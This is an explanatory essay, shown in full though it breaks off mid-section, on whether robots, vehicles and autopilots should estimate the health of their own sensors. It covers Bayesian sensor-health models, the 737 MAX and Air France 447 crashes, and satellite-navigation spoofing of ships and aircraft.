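# Should AI systems model the fallibility of their own sensors?

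## What it means for a machine to doubt its sensors

A robot, a self-driving car or an autopilot can detect its surroundings only through its sensors. Cameras record light, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, satellite receivers calculate position from radio signals, and gyroscopes track the machine's rotation. Software combines these measurements into an estimate of the surroundings and acts on it. Any of the measurements can be wrong. Ice blocks a probe, mud covers a lens, a video stream freezes on its last frame, and people sometimes deliberately feed a sensor a false signal. Control engineers, roboticists and security researchers have worked on such failures for decades, mostly separately. The failures are now a problem for AI as well, because large neural networks do more and more of the processing that turns camera images into movement.

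The question is whether a system of this kind should explicitly estimate the condition of its own sensors as well as the state of the world. It might not need to, because training can make it tolerant of bad input, a separate program can check for problems, and hardware can prove which device a signal came from. Doubting sensors can also be dangerous, as can trusting them. Air France 447 crashed after its autopilot disconnected in response to inconsistent airspeed readings and the pilots lost control. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their flight control software acted on false readings from a single sensor.

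### From signal to action

The sensor pipeline is the chain from a physical signal through sensor hardware, transmission and processing to the data a system acts on. When a self-driving car approaches a van parked in its path, its lidar sends out pulses, times the echoes and turns each one into a point in space. A cable carries the time-stamped points to a computer, where a neural network draws a box around one cluster and labels it a vehicle. Other software merges the box with the camera's detections, tracks it from frame to frame, predicts where it will be in a few seconds and plans a path, and a controller works the brakes. The percept is what the system takes its sensors to be reporting at that moment, in this case a van some distance ahead. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (security researchers' shorthand for a "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor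 attacks and found much the same layout in cars, ground robots and drones. Speeds vary considerably, and a drone's innermost control loop may run 400 times a second, which leaves little time to check the data.

Errors can enter at every stage of perception. Fog scatters lidar pulses before they return. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, lists bias, drift, saturation, dropout, dirt, misalignment and wrong time stamps as sensor faults. Gradual faults are the hardest to catch because the readings stay plausible as accuracy declines. Data can also reach the computer late, so a distance that was correct half a second ago may now be wrong. Even when the image is good, the neural network may misread it. Often an error has more than one source. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, sorts the sources of perceptual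 trouble into the machine itself, its environment and its target. Glare involves all three, because sunlight shining into the camera saturates the image and hides an approaching car.

A sensor error may not affect how a vehicle drives. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, another survey, separates a deviation in the signal from the resulting error in the system's estimate, and both of these from a failure, in which the error breaks a safety requirement. A tracker may drop an object that appears in only one frame, or the camera may outweigh the lidar when the software merges the two. As Zhang and colleagues stress, fooling one component is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle will crash. Feedback can also make an error worse. Bulusu gives the example of a drone whose gyroscope responds to sound. A tone adds a small bias to the measured rotation, which biases the estimate of the drone's attitude, and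 the controller destabilises the aircraft by correcting a motion that never happened.

### Faults and spoofing

A fault is an unintended sensor error, such as a frozen image or an error caused by ice, dirt or a broken part. Spoofing means deliberately feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming is cruder and drowns out the true signal, so the sensor reports nothing usable. Some writers, including Bulusu, use "fault" for spoofing too, since the downstream software receives a wrong number either way. But the distinction matters because unintended errors and spoofed ones have different statistics.

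A sensor fault, such as mud on a car's camera lens, is usually unrelated to what the system is trying to do, and a maintenance log gives some idea of how often it occurs. A spoofer, however, chooses errors for their effect. Standard estimators assume that noise follows a certain statistical distribution, and Bulusu notes that attackers have produced errors that fit it. A detector that looks only for statistical anomalies may therefore miss them.

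The contrast is not absolute. Fog and glare come when driving is already dangerous, so faults can cluster at bad moments without anyone choosing them. If several sensors share a clock, a power supply or a calibration procedure, one flaw can also corrupt them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. And when calibration drifts, the software that merges the sensors' readings will misread the scene even if every sensor works.

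Cryptography deals with only part of this. A digital signature can show that data came from a particular lidar and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the light entering the lidar came from a real van.

### Sensor health as a hidden variable

The standard mathematical model for an agent that cannot see the world directly is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came out of operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra explained it to AI researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), using the example of a robot that moves around an office building and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. The true situation is a hidden state s. The robot receives an observation o, and its observation model, P(o | s), gives the probability of each reading in each possible state. The full model also includes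 the available actions, the probabilities of their effects on the state, and a reward to maximise. The robot's "belief" is just a probability for every state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each move and each reading.

Not detecting something is also evidence. In a toy example, a robot is in a corridor of four cells, one of which is the goal, and is equally likely to start in any of the other three. It tries twice to move east, with a 90% chance of success each time, and never sees the goal. The probability that it is now in the easternmost cell is 74%.

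The method finds the best behaviour given, in the words of Kaelbling and colleagues, "a complete and correct model", and an observation model written for a working camera is not correct for a frozen one. One remedy is to add a further hidden quantity, a sensor-health variable h, with values such as working, faulty and spoofed. The observation model becomes P(o | s, h), with a separate set of probabilities for each condition of the sensor, and Bayes' rule gives

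P(s, h | o) ∝ P(o | s, h) P(s) P(h)

where ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every combination of s and h, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. Formally h is just one more piece of the hidden state. In practice it changes what a surprising reading can mean, since the surprise may now lie in the world or in the instrument. Multiplying P(s) by P(h) does assume that the two are unrelated beforehand. That suits a worn-out part better than it suits fog, or an attacker who waits for a particular moment; for those cases P(h | s) should replace P(h).

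Suppose an obstacle is present 1% of the time, and a properly working lidar reports 99% of obstacles and falsely reports one in 0.1% of clear moments. Over a million moments, 10,000 contain an obstacle, and the lidar reports 9,900 of them. The other 990,000 are clear and produce 990 false reports. Of the 10,890 reports in total, 9,900 are true, so when the lidar reports an obstacle, there is a 91% chance that one is present.

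Now let the lidar be in a spoofed condition with probability 0.001, and let a spoofed lidar always report an obstacle. That adds roughly 990 false reports, doubling the total, and the figure drops to 83%. If the probability of spoofing is 0.05, some 50,000 false reports stand against much the same number of true ones, and the figure is 16%. Nothing about the reading itself has changed. (Sixteen percent is still ample reason to slow down.)

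The result for 0.001 changes if the system also has a camera whose errors are independent of the lidar's. Suppose the camera misses 10% of obstacles, correctly reports nothing 99% of the time when there is no obstacle, and is reporting nothing now. It would report nothing alongside about 990 of the true lidar reports and about 1,960 of the false ones, so the probability of an obstacle falls from 83% to 34%. The remaining 66% is split almost evenly between a stray error by a healthy lidar and spoofing. A single probability for "obstacle" would leave out that split, which matters for what to do next. A second look is useful because a stray error will most likely be gone in the following frame, while a spoofed one may persist. POMDPs handle this without special machinery because they treat actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way, and slowing down does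 both.

The example assumes that the camera's errors are independent of the lidar's. If the camera had also reported an obstacle, the probability would have risen to 99.8%, but only because of this independence. When sensor errors have a common cause, agreement between the sensors is weak evidence, and there are strict limits on how many false sensors a system can outvote. The example also assumes that a spoofed lidar always reports an obstacle. In the model, a lidar that reports no obstacle must therefore be healthy, which would be the wrong conclusion if an attack had erased obstacles.

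### Confidence in a label, confidence in the input

Probabilities like these are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of the claims it holds at 80% confidence, 80% turn out to be true. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, and it is established only for the conditions under which it was measured.

Perception networks usually attach a confidence to each label. Suppose a camera freezes while the road is empty. The network labels the frame "clear road" with 99% confidence, which is reasonable as a description of the picture, but the 99% doesn't measure whether the picture is current. A network trained on working cameras estimates P(s | o, h = working), the probability that the road is in state s given the reading o and a working sensor. The planner needs P(s | o), which is the average of P(s | o,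 h) over every condition h the sensor might be in, weighted by how likely each condition is given the reading.

In the lidar example, the 91% is the network's kind of confidence, and it could be perfectly calibrated on every healthy lidar ever tested. A report from a spoofed lidar carries no information about the obstacle, so the obstacle's probability stays at 1%. If the prior probability of spoofing is 0.001, a report makes it about 8% likely that the lidar is spoofed. Weighting the 91% by 0.92 and the 1% by 0.08 gives roughly the 83% from before. This is why a calibrated model may still rely on degraded sensing, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns.

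The belief about h is easier to calibrate for faults than for spoofing. Operators can count breakdowns, and Williams proposes models that predict how likely a detector is to find a car given the fog, the light and the state of the camera. Spoofing has no steady rate to count, because it depends on who wants to interfere and where, and an attacker may adapt to the defence. The difference between 83% and 16% comes from one number, and a designer may have no good way to estimate it. This is probably the most serious difficulty for explicit sensor-health beliefs.

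### A theory of illusions for machines

*From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks on lidars, satellite receivers and microphones with the same theory as virtual reality, film and stage magic. In this theory, an agent called the producer alters the environment to change what another agent, the receiver, perceives. The receiver can be a person, a fruit fly or a robot.

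They define an illusion precisely. The receiver has an observation model, which describes how states of the world produce readings. If no state could have produced its readings under that model, the perception is implausible. If some states could have, but none of them corresponds to the real situation, the receiver is under an illusion. For a single reading from any sensor, this can happen only where the observation model differs from the true relation between world and reading.

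The theory also explains why extra sensors help. Suppose a receiver locates itself by its distances from radio towers. With one tower, a false distance is plausible because a whole circle of positions fits it. With two, false distances are plausible only if their circles meet. With three, even a small change to the signals leaves the circles with no point in common, which makes the perception implausible. A cross-sensor consistency check works on the same principle, testing whether the readings from two or more sensors fit the same world. It detects only implausibility, so it will miss false readings that are consistent with each other.

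LaValle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people triggered a robot vacuum cleaner's contact sensor where there was no wall. The robot mapped a smaller room than the real one and reported that it had finished cleaning, although its depth sensor had detected some of the walls farther away. A variable for sensor health would have let the robot represent the possibility that something other than a wall was triggering the contact sensor. However, if the deception had reached every sensor, the robot could still have calculated that a wall was the more likely explanation.

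### Four designs

The simplest design trusts the input, which amounts to fixing h at "working". Such a system may still model ordinary noise, for instance with a Kalman filter, the usual method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, but it cannot represent the possibility that an instrument has stopped measuring. Much of current robotics is built this way. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large models, finds that today's vision-language-action models cannot diagnose errors as they act.

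Designers can instead train a system to be robust without representing sensor health. Domain randomization varies a simulator's appearance and physics so that a robot copes better with reality, while adversarial training uses attacked or corrupted inputs. A network trained on bad input may learn to discount it, in effect averaging over h without a variable for it. The mix of clean and corrupted examples then serves as P(h), whether or not the designers intended it to. This design lacks an output that could trigger a fallback, such as stopping or handing control to a person when a sensor seems unreliable.

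A separate monitor outside the agent can check its perception for faults. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) treats the perception software as a black box and tests its outputs, for example by checking whether the obstacles from the lidar match those from the camera. A mismatch shows that something is wrong (fault detection) but not which component failed (fault identification). To identify the fault, one of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed tests, and others use probabilities or a trained network. Preferring the smallest set is sensible for accidental faults but riskier against an attacker, who may corrupt several components together. In a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios, typically with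 less than five milliseconds of computing. An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), shows how to compute an upper bound on the number of faulty modules that such a monitor can detect.

The remaining design gives the agent itself beliefs about sensor health. *Semantics-Aware Active Fault Detection in Status Updating Systems* (Stamatakis, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version, in which a monitoring agent receives occasional updates from a remote sensor. When no update arrives, the sensor may be healthy with nothing to send, the sensor may be faulty, or the radio link may be down. The agent keeps a probability for each possibility and can, at a penalty, probe the sensor, which forces a healthy one to produce an update. For some values of the penalty, the best policy is a threshold rule. Probing helps because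 passive monitoring misses a fault whenever faulty and normal behaviour look alike.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) comes closer to the formula above. At a city intersection, cars and roadside units pool their lidar detections, and some of these contributors may be compromised. The system jointly estimates the positions of objects and a trust score between 0 and 1 for every contributor and every object. Because trust can't be measured directly, the system infers it by comparing what each contributor reported with what it should have been able to detect, given its position and anything blocking its view. It then gives less weight to contributors with low scores. In simulation, this removed 94% of the error that attacks had added and identified compromised contributors with close to 90% accuracy.

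Hallyburton and Pajic consider the method robust enough to deploy, but simulated traffic is weak evidence for that conclusion. The method also assumes that the central computer doing the scoring is sound. Their trust score combines competence and integrity, so a low score could mean either a broken lidar or a spoofed one. The right fallback may differ, because a broken lidar needs repair while a spoofed one may work again a street further on.

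## Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447: failed sensors in airliners

Airliners have carried spare sensors for decades, along with software that compares them, and crash investigators publish detailed accounts of what the instruments recorded. The two 737 MAX crashes and the crash of Air France 447 all began with faults rather than attacks, but the investigators' reports describe opposite failures. The software on the 737 MAX never compared its false reading with that of a second sensor on the same aircraft, whereas the computers on Air France 447 detected the bad readings within seconds and stopped using them.

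### How one false reading brought down the 737 MAX

The faulty sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX has a small vane on each side of the fuselage to measure this angle. Its engines are larger than the previous 737's and mounted higher and farther forward, and at high angles of attack they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), notes that airliners do not normally fly in the conditions that made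 MCAS necessary.

The original MCAS used only one of the two vanes. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that vane was a replacement that had been miscalibrated in an earlier repair. Its angle-of-attack reading was high even in ordinary flight. MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, moving the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots moved it back with the trim switches on the control wheel. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later, because the reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again. Each command added a fixed amount of movement wherever the stabilizer already was, so the total could grow until pulling on the control column no longer held the nose up.

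The cycle repeated 24 times, according to *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* in Leeham News, an aviation trade publication. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA had only preliminary and interim findings from Ethiopia, but it identified the same failure in both accidents.

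Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, so the sensor was not the only cause. Neither the repair shop nor the mechanics who installed the vane caught the miscalibration. The plane had a cockpit alert for disagreement between the vanes, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

The pilots' repeated corrections were evidence that the reading was false, but MCAS used them only as a reset signal. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that the vane is right, and that pilots are ten times as likely to trim straight back after a false activation as after a genuine one. Two such corrections would bring the odds down to even, and a third would make them 10 to 1 against the vane. The real drop would be slower because one crew's corrections aren't independent. A system with a sensor-health variable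 could have calculated from these corrections that the vane was probably wrong, without a second vane for comparison.

### What the redesign compares

The new software reads both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, it turns off MCAS and a related function that adjusts the stabilizer for speed. Both stay off for the rest of the flight, and a warning light comes on. Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees to allow for mechanical tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. With two vanes, the software can detect a fault but can't identify which vane has it, so it stops using both. Losing MCAS matters little because pilots so rarely need it.

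When the vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result, so a signal that swings up and down has little effect.

Other changes limit the damage if a false reading gets through. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. The reading must first have been low with the flaps up, so a vane stuck at a high value since take-off can't trigger MCAS. The trim switches no longer reset MCAS. It also stops before it moves the stabilizer so far that the pilots could not hold level flight with the control column alone.

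The FAA also distinguishes between two kinds of sensor failure. If a wire breaks, the unit that processes the vane's signal detects the break and stops labeling the data "valid". MCAS then continues using the remaining vane. A bent or miscalibrated vane still works electrically, so its wrong readings keep the "valid" label, and only a comparison with the other vane can reveal the error. That comparison would miss the error if both vanes had the same miscalibration, and it is impossible after a broken wire because only one vane's readings remain. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and if one occurred, MCAS could give only a single command.

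### When to act on a doubted report

Whether to act on a report depends on the probability p that it is true and on the cost of each possible mistake. Acting is the better choice when

p × (cost of ignoring a true report) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting on a false one)

If ignoring a true report is k times as bad as acting on a false one, acting minimizes expected harm whenever p, the probability that the report is true, is greater than 1/(1 + k). If ignoring a real obstacle is 100 times worse than braking for nothing, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. In the earlier lidar example, a high risk of spoofing greatly reduced the probability of an obstacle, but the car should still brake because the resulting 16% is far above the threshold. If needless braking counts as 1 unit of harm, braking has an expected harm of 0.84 and driving on has an expected harm of 16.

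With the original MCAS, by contrast, ignoring a genuine high reading would have left the pilot with a control column that felt too light, while acting repeatedly on a false one could destroy the aircraft. If the second mistake is 100 times worse, the probability p that the reading is genuine has to exceed 99% before MCAS should act. Even a very reliable vane may not reach that on its own, because genuinely high angles of attack are rare in airline service, so a good share of the high readings may be errors. The redesigned MCAS compares the vanes, which raises p for the readings that pass, and its limits make acting on a false reading much less harmful, which lowers the threshold.

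The rule compares only two actions. When there are more, the system should choose the one with the lowest expected loss. The loss from rejecting a reading depends on what the system does instead.

### Air France 447: detection without a working fallback

An Airbus A330 calculates its airspeed from the total pressure of the oncoming air, measured by forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes, and the static pressure around the aircraft, measured by other sensors. It has three probes, each feeding a separate computer. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably collected in the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. The measured pressure fell, which lowered the calculated speeds.

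The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one strays too far from the other two, they drop it and average the remaining two. If those then diverge, they reject both. This works when one probe fails, but if two probes ice up together, the middle value may be false and the outlier may be the only correct speed. The A330 has another check, which trips when the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check can catch failures with a common cause that voting would miss, because it compares the speed with its value a moment earlier.

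According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight controls were "reacting as designed" when they rejected the data and disconnected the autopilot. They also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Starting 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. Icing did not make any speed display wrong for much more than a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

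The aircraft's systems had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the crew received no clear message about it. The messages they did receive listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of the automatic thrust control. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. The crossbars that show a pilot where to steer disappeared and came back several times, because they return automatically once two speeds agree. They returned once when at least two of the three speeds were wrong, so at least one of the speeds that agreed was false. Later, they indicated a slight nose-up input just as the stall was approaching, though the BEA isn't certain that the pilot followed them.

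A rule for rejecting invalid sensor readings made matters worse. When all measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the vanes that measure the angle need airflow to work. This prevents false warnings, but during the stall it silenced a correct one. Lowering the nose raised the measured speed and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by pulling back on the stick.

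Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, and spoofed satellite signals have since given pilots more reason to distrust their alarms. By the rule above, doubt alone does not justify ignoring a stall warning, because failing to respond to a real stall can be fatal, whereas lowering the nose in response to a false warning usually means losing some altitude. The pilot may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast and that lowering the nose would be dangerous. But the BEA notes that drag makes a modern airliner extremely unlikely to exceed the speeds its manufacturer has shown to be safe.

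The crew had a good fallback that did not depend on the Pitot probes. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to turn off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. Even in the degraded mode, the flight controls kept the aircraft nearly level with hardly any pitch input from the pilot, although the crew would have needed to add some thrust.

### Handing over to people

Both designs relied on pilots to handle what the automation could not. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and the crew used cut-out switches to disable the stabilizer motor and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could do the same, and after the crash it ordered a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe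 flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

Airbus and the regulators had made a similar assumption about lost airspeed. The BEA studied earlier incidents in cruise and found that crews did not seem to have used the emergency manoeuvre in any of them. This had attracted little attention because the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths anyway. After the accident, test pilots working for the European regulator tried multiple probe blockages in a simulator and confirmed the existing severity rating, "major". This is weak evidence of how an ordinary crew would cope at night, since test pilots in a simulator expect something to fail.

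According to the BEA, a handover works only if the signal stands out enough to interrupt what the crew is doing and quickly identifies the problem. The crew must also have practised the first actions until they are automatic, and nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different response. On Air France 447 the autopilot alarm stood out but did not identify the problem, and the co-pilots had never practised the procedure at high altitude. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The second pilot then switched the right-hand display to another source of airspeed just as the original source was recovering, which kept a false speed on the screen for longer.

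A fallback also needs a rule for trusting the sensor again. The A330's crossbars return after the measured speeds have agreed for about one second. In 2010 the European regulator told crews in this situation not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been consistent for 30 seconds, because the autopilot might otherwise pitch the aircraft sharply. The redesigned MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. That suits a function pilots seldom need, but a crew can't easily do without airspeed readings for the rest of an ocean crossing.

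### Was this just bad engineering?

One could object that these accidents call for better engineering and have little to do with whether machines should doubt their sensors. Leeham News argues that MCAS needed very little change. If it had waited for the angle of attack to fall below the threshold before resetting, a false activation would have caused no trouble. Air France, for its part, was already replacing its Pitot probes with a newer model and had modified the first aircraft two days before the accident. (The newer probes might not have been enough, since the European regulator later allowed only one of them per aircraft.)

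The objection is largely right for the 737 MAX. A limit on what MCAS can do protects the aircraft even if both vanes fail together, and nobody has to estimate p. But such limits suit functions that rarely need their full power. A car that could only brake gently would be safer when its lidar reported a false obstacle but more dangerous when the obstacle was real.

Comparing the two vanes is already a simple way of modeling sensor fallibility. It treats sensor health as a variable with two values, separated by a threshold that engineers set by hand. This works well because both vanes measure the same angle, engineers know how much their readings normally differ, and turning MCAS off does little harm. Few of these conditions hold for a neural network interpreting camera images, so the case for estimating sensor health is stronger there.

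Air France 447 is a harder case for both sides. Better probes would have made the fault rarer but would not have prepared the crew to handle it. The A330's computers had already detected that the airspeed readings might be wrong and responded. A more precise probability of sensor failure would have helped only if the computers had used it to give the pilots a clear message or to hold a safe pitch and thrust automatically.

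## False satellite positions at sea and in the air

Ice in the Pitot probes of Air France 447 made the measured airspeeds disagree, which is how the computers detected the fault. False satellite signals may not cause such a disagreement, because they can reach every receiver on a ship or aircraft at once and make them all report the same wrong position. They are also a routine problem in parts of the world, whereas most known attacks on lidars and cameras are experiments.

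### How a receiver comes to accept a false signal

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its own clock error. An error of one microsecond in a signal's travel time changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

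Satellite navigation signals are faint by the time they reach the ground. Civilian signals have a public format so that anyone can build a receiver, and most contain nothing to prove who sent them. A receiver can therefore lock on to a stronger counterfeit and calculate a false position from it. Every part of the receiver still works, but its observation model doesn't allow for signals from anything other than a satellite.

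The European Space Agency article *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) explains that jamming makes the blue dot on a phone's map disappear, while spoofing puts it in the wrong place. A crew or an autopilot can detect a missing position and switch to another way of navigating, but a spoofed receiver keeps producing positions that look normal.

### A yacht in 2013 and a container ship in 2025

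In June 2013, aerospace engineering students from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS receiver of a yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, in a planned demonstration from on board. Their false signals gradually took over from the real ones, and the yacht appeared to drift off its track. The crew steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off course. The demonstration showed that spoofing could redirect a ship without any obvious failure on the bridge, but it did not show that anyone was spoofing commercial ships.

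The best-known suspected case since then is the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship that was sailing from Sudan to Jeddah. It ran aground on 10 May 2025 about 20 nautical miles north-west of Jeddah, according to a casualty notice from the marine claims firm WK Webster (2025). The day before, a British naval reporting centre had received several reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea, according to Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025). Large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which transmits their identity and satellite position to other ships and to shore. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that the Antonia's AIS positions jumped about and at one point put it some 80 km inland.

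Three maritime data companies (Windward, Pole Star Global and Lloyd's List Intelligence) inferred, mainly from tracking data, that false signals caused the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the shipping line had not publicly confirmed this. Pole Star's analyst called the cause "jamming" but described fake signals that the GPS unit accepted as genuine, which is spoofing. AIS data show the position that a ship's receiver calculated, but not which position the officers were steering by or whether anyone was checking the radar. A bridge crew would hardly believe a position 80 km inland, so the interference may have left them without a usable position instead of giving them a convincing false one.

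A later study, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the case that someone was spoofing ships there. In AIS data from 21 January 2025, before the accident, a bulk carrier called the Charmous appears to jump on to a straight line running out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 nearby ships show the same displacement at overlapping times. False tracks in this area followed the same latitude as the Antonia's false track to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. That is good evidence of a common source, but the study relies on earlier reports for the cause of the grounding.

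### How common the interference is

Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 31 areas where several ships at once repeatedly reported impossible movements, and they judge the evidence for spoofing to be strong in at least 22. Outside reports also document spoofing in 13 of these, while the pattern of movements is the only evidence for the other nine. In the Black Sea, ships seemed to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, many appeared to jump to the same spot near an airport in Jordan, probably because air defences were sending false signals to drones and the ships' receivers picked them up too.

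For aircraft, a regional report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lists 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Spoofing reports were growing by 375%, compared with 58% for jamming. A separate workgroup estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in a single month in the summer of 2024. This figure and ICAO's don't show a trend, because one estimates affected flights and the other counts reports. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites more than 10,000 ships affected in the second quarter of 2025, but doesn't distinguish jamming from spoofing.

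As far as anyone has reported, the European incidents of November 2026 were jamming. On 9 November, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost GPS for about 20 minutes, and seven had navigation problems while landing. One KLM crew reported that both its GPS systems had failed. A data analyst traced the interference to the North Sea, where a Russian convoy was sailing, but there is no proof the ships were responsible, according to Gore-Langton's *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (2026). Dutch air traffic control considers deliberate jamming plausible and says flight safety was not compromised, according to a news report carried in RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026).

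On 21 and 22 November, GPS jamming from an unknown source spread over eastern Sweden and the Åland islands. *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden* (Andersen, 2026) reports that two Swedish authorities described it differently. The air navigation service placed the disruption in Finnish airspace and reported no problems at Stockholm's Arlanda airport. The transport agency called the episode serious and said it had probably never seen so much jamming over several days. The tracking service Flightradar24 reported GPS disruption on 40 to 50% of Arlanda flights. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and then landed on time from another direction. In these cases, crews knew that they had lost GPS, and they had other ways to navigate.

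An incident off California was harder to classify as jamming or spoofing. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages within an hour. One ship's AIS stopped transmitting for most of that time, which fits jamming, while a container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots, which looks like spoofing. Haley and Goward (2026) say in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that the likely source was an American GPS test. The US Coast Guard publishes schedules of such tests, but many of the mariners may not have known about this one.

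### Comparing satellites with one another

A receiver's built-in defence is to check whether the satellite signals are consistent, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. With four satellites there is exactly one solution, so an error in any signal shifts the calculated position. A fifth satellite makes the problem overdetermined, so the receiver finds the position that best fits all five distances and checks the remaining errors. If they are too large, at least one signal is wrong. With six satellites, the receiver can drop each in turn and see which omission makes the rest consistent.

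Engineers designed RAIM to detect a satellite with a bad clock or a corrupted message. It works badly against a spoofer who imitates the whole set of satellites, because the false distances can all be consistent with one false position. The leftover errors are then small, and the check passes even though a single transmitter produced all the signals.

Carrying several receivers helps against a fault, provided something compares them. *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland*, a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes a ship with three GPS units in May 2022. One began to give wrong positions, probably because of its antenna. As on the original 737 MAX, the equipment used only one of the sensors on board. The electronic chart, the radars and the AIS all took their position from the faulty unit, so they all showed the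 same error. No alarm sounded because the unit wrongly indicated that its accuracy was acceptable.

Comparing the three units would probably have exposed the bad antenna. It would help much less against spoofing, because nearby receivers can all lock on to the same false signals. Advice to shipping sometimes fails to make this distinction. MSCIO (2025), the EU's maritime security centre for the Indian Ocean, suggests either a redundant navigation system or an additional satellite receiver, but only the first is a real safeguard against a convincing false signal. Robot fleets have a similar problem when several robots share spoofed positions.

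### Testing a position against a prediction

A ship or aircraft can't move arbitrarily fast, so a navigation system can also compare each new position with the predicted one. A Kalman filter already calculates the difference, called the innovation, along with its expected size.

Take one direction, say north–south. If the predicted position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 metres and the receiver has one of 4 metres, and the errors are independent, their variances add up: 9 + 16 = 25. The innovation should therefore have a standard deviation of 5 metres. Now the reported position jumps 20 metres from the prediction. The test squares the innovation and divides it by the expected variance:

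20² / (3² + 4²) = 400 / 25 = 16

When everything works and the errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of scores fall below 6.63, so the filter rejects this reading. A score of 16 or more would occur by chance about once in 16,000 readings. At one reading a second, the 99% threshold would reject 36 good readings an hour, so practical systems may set it higher or wait for several bad scores in a row.

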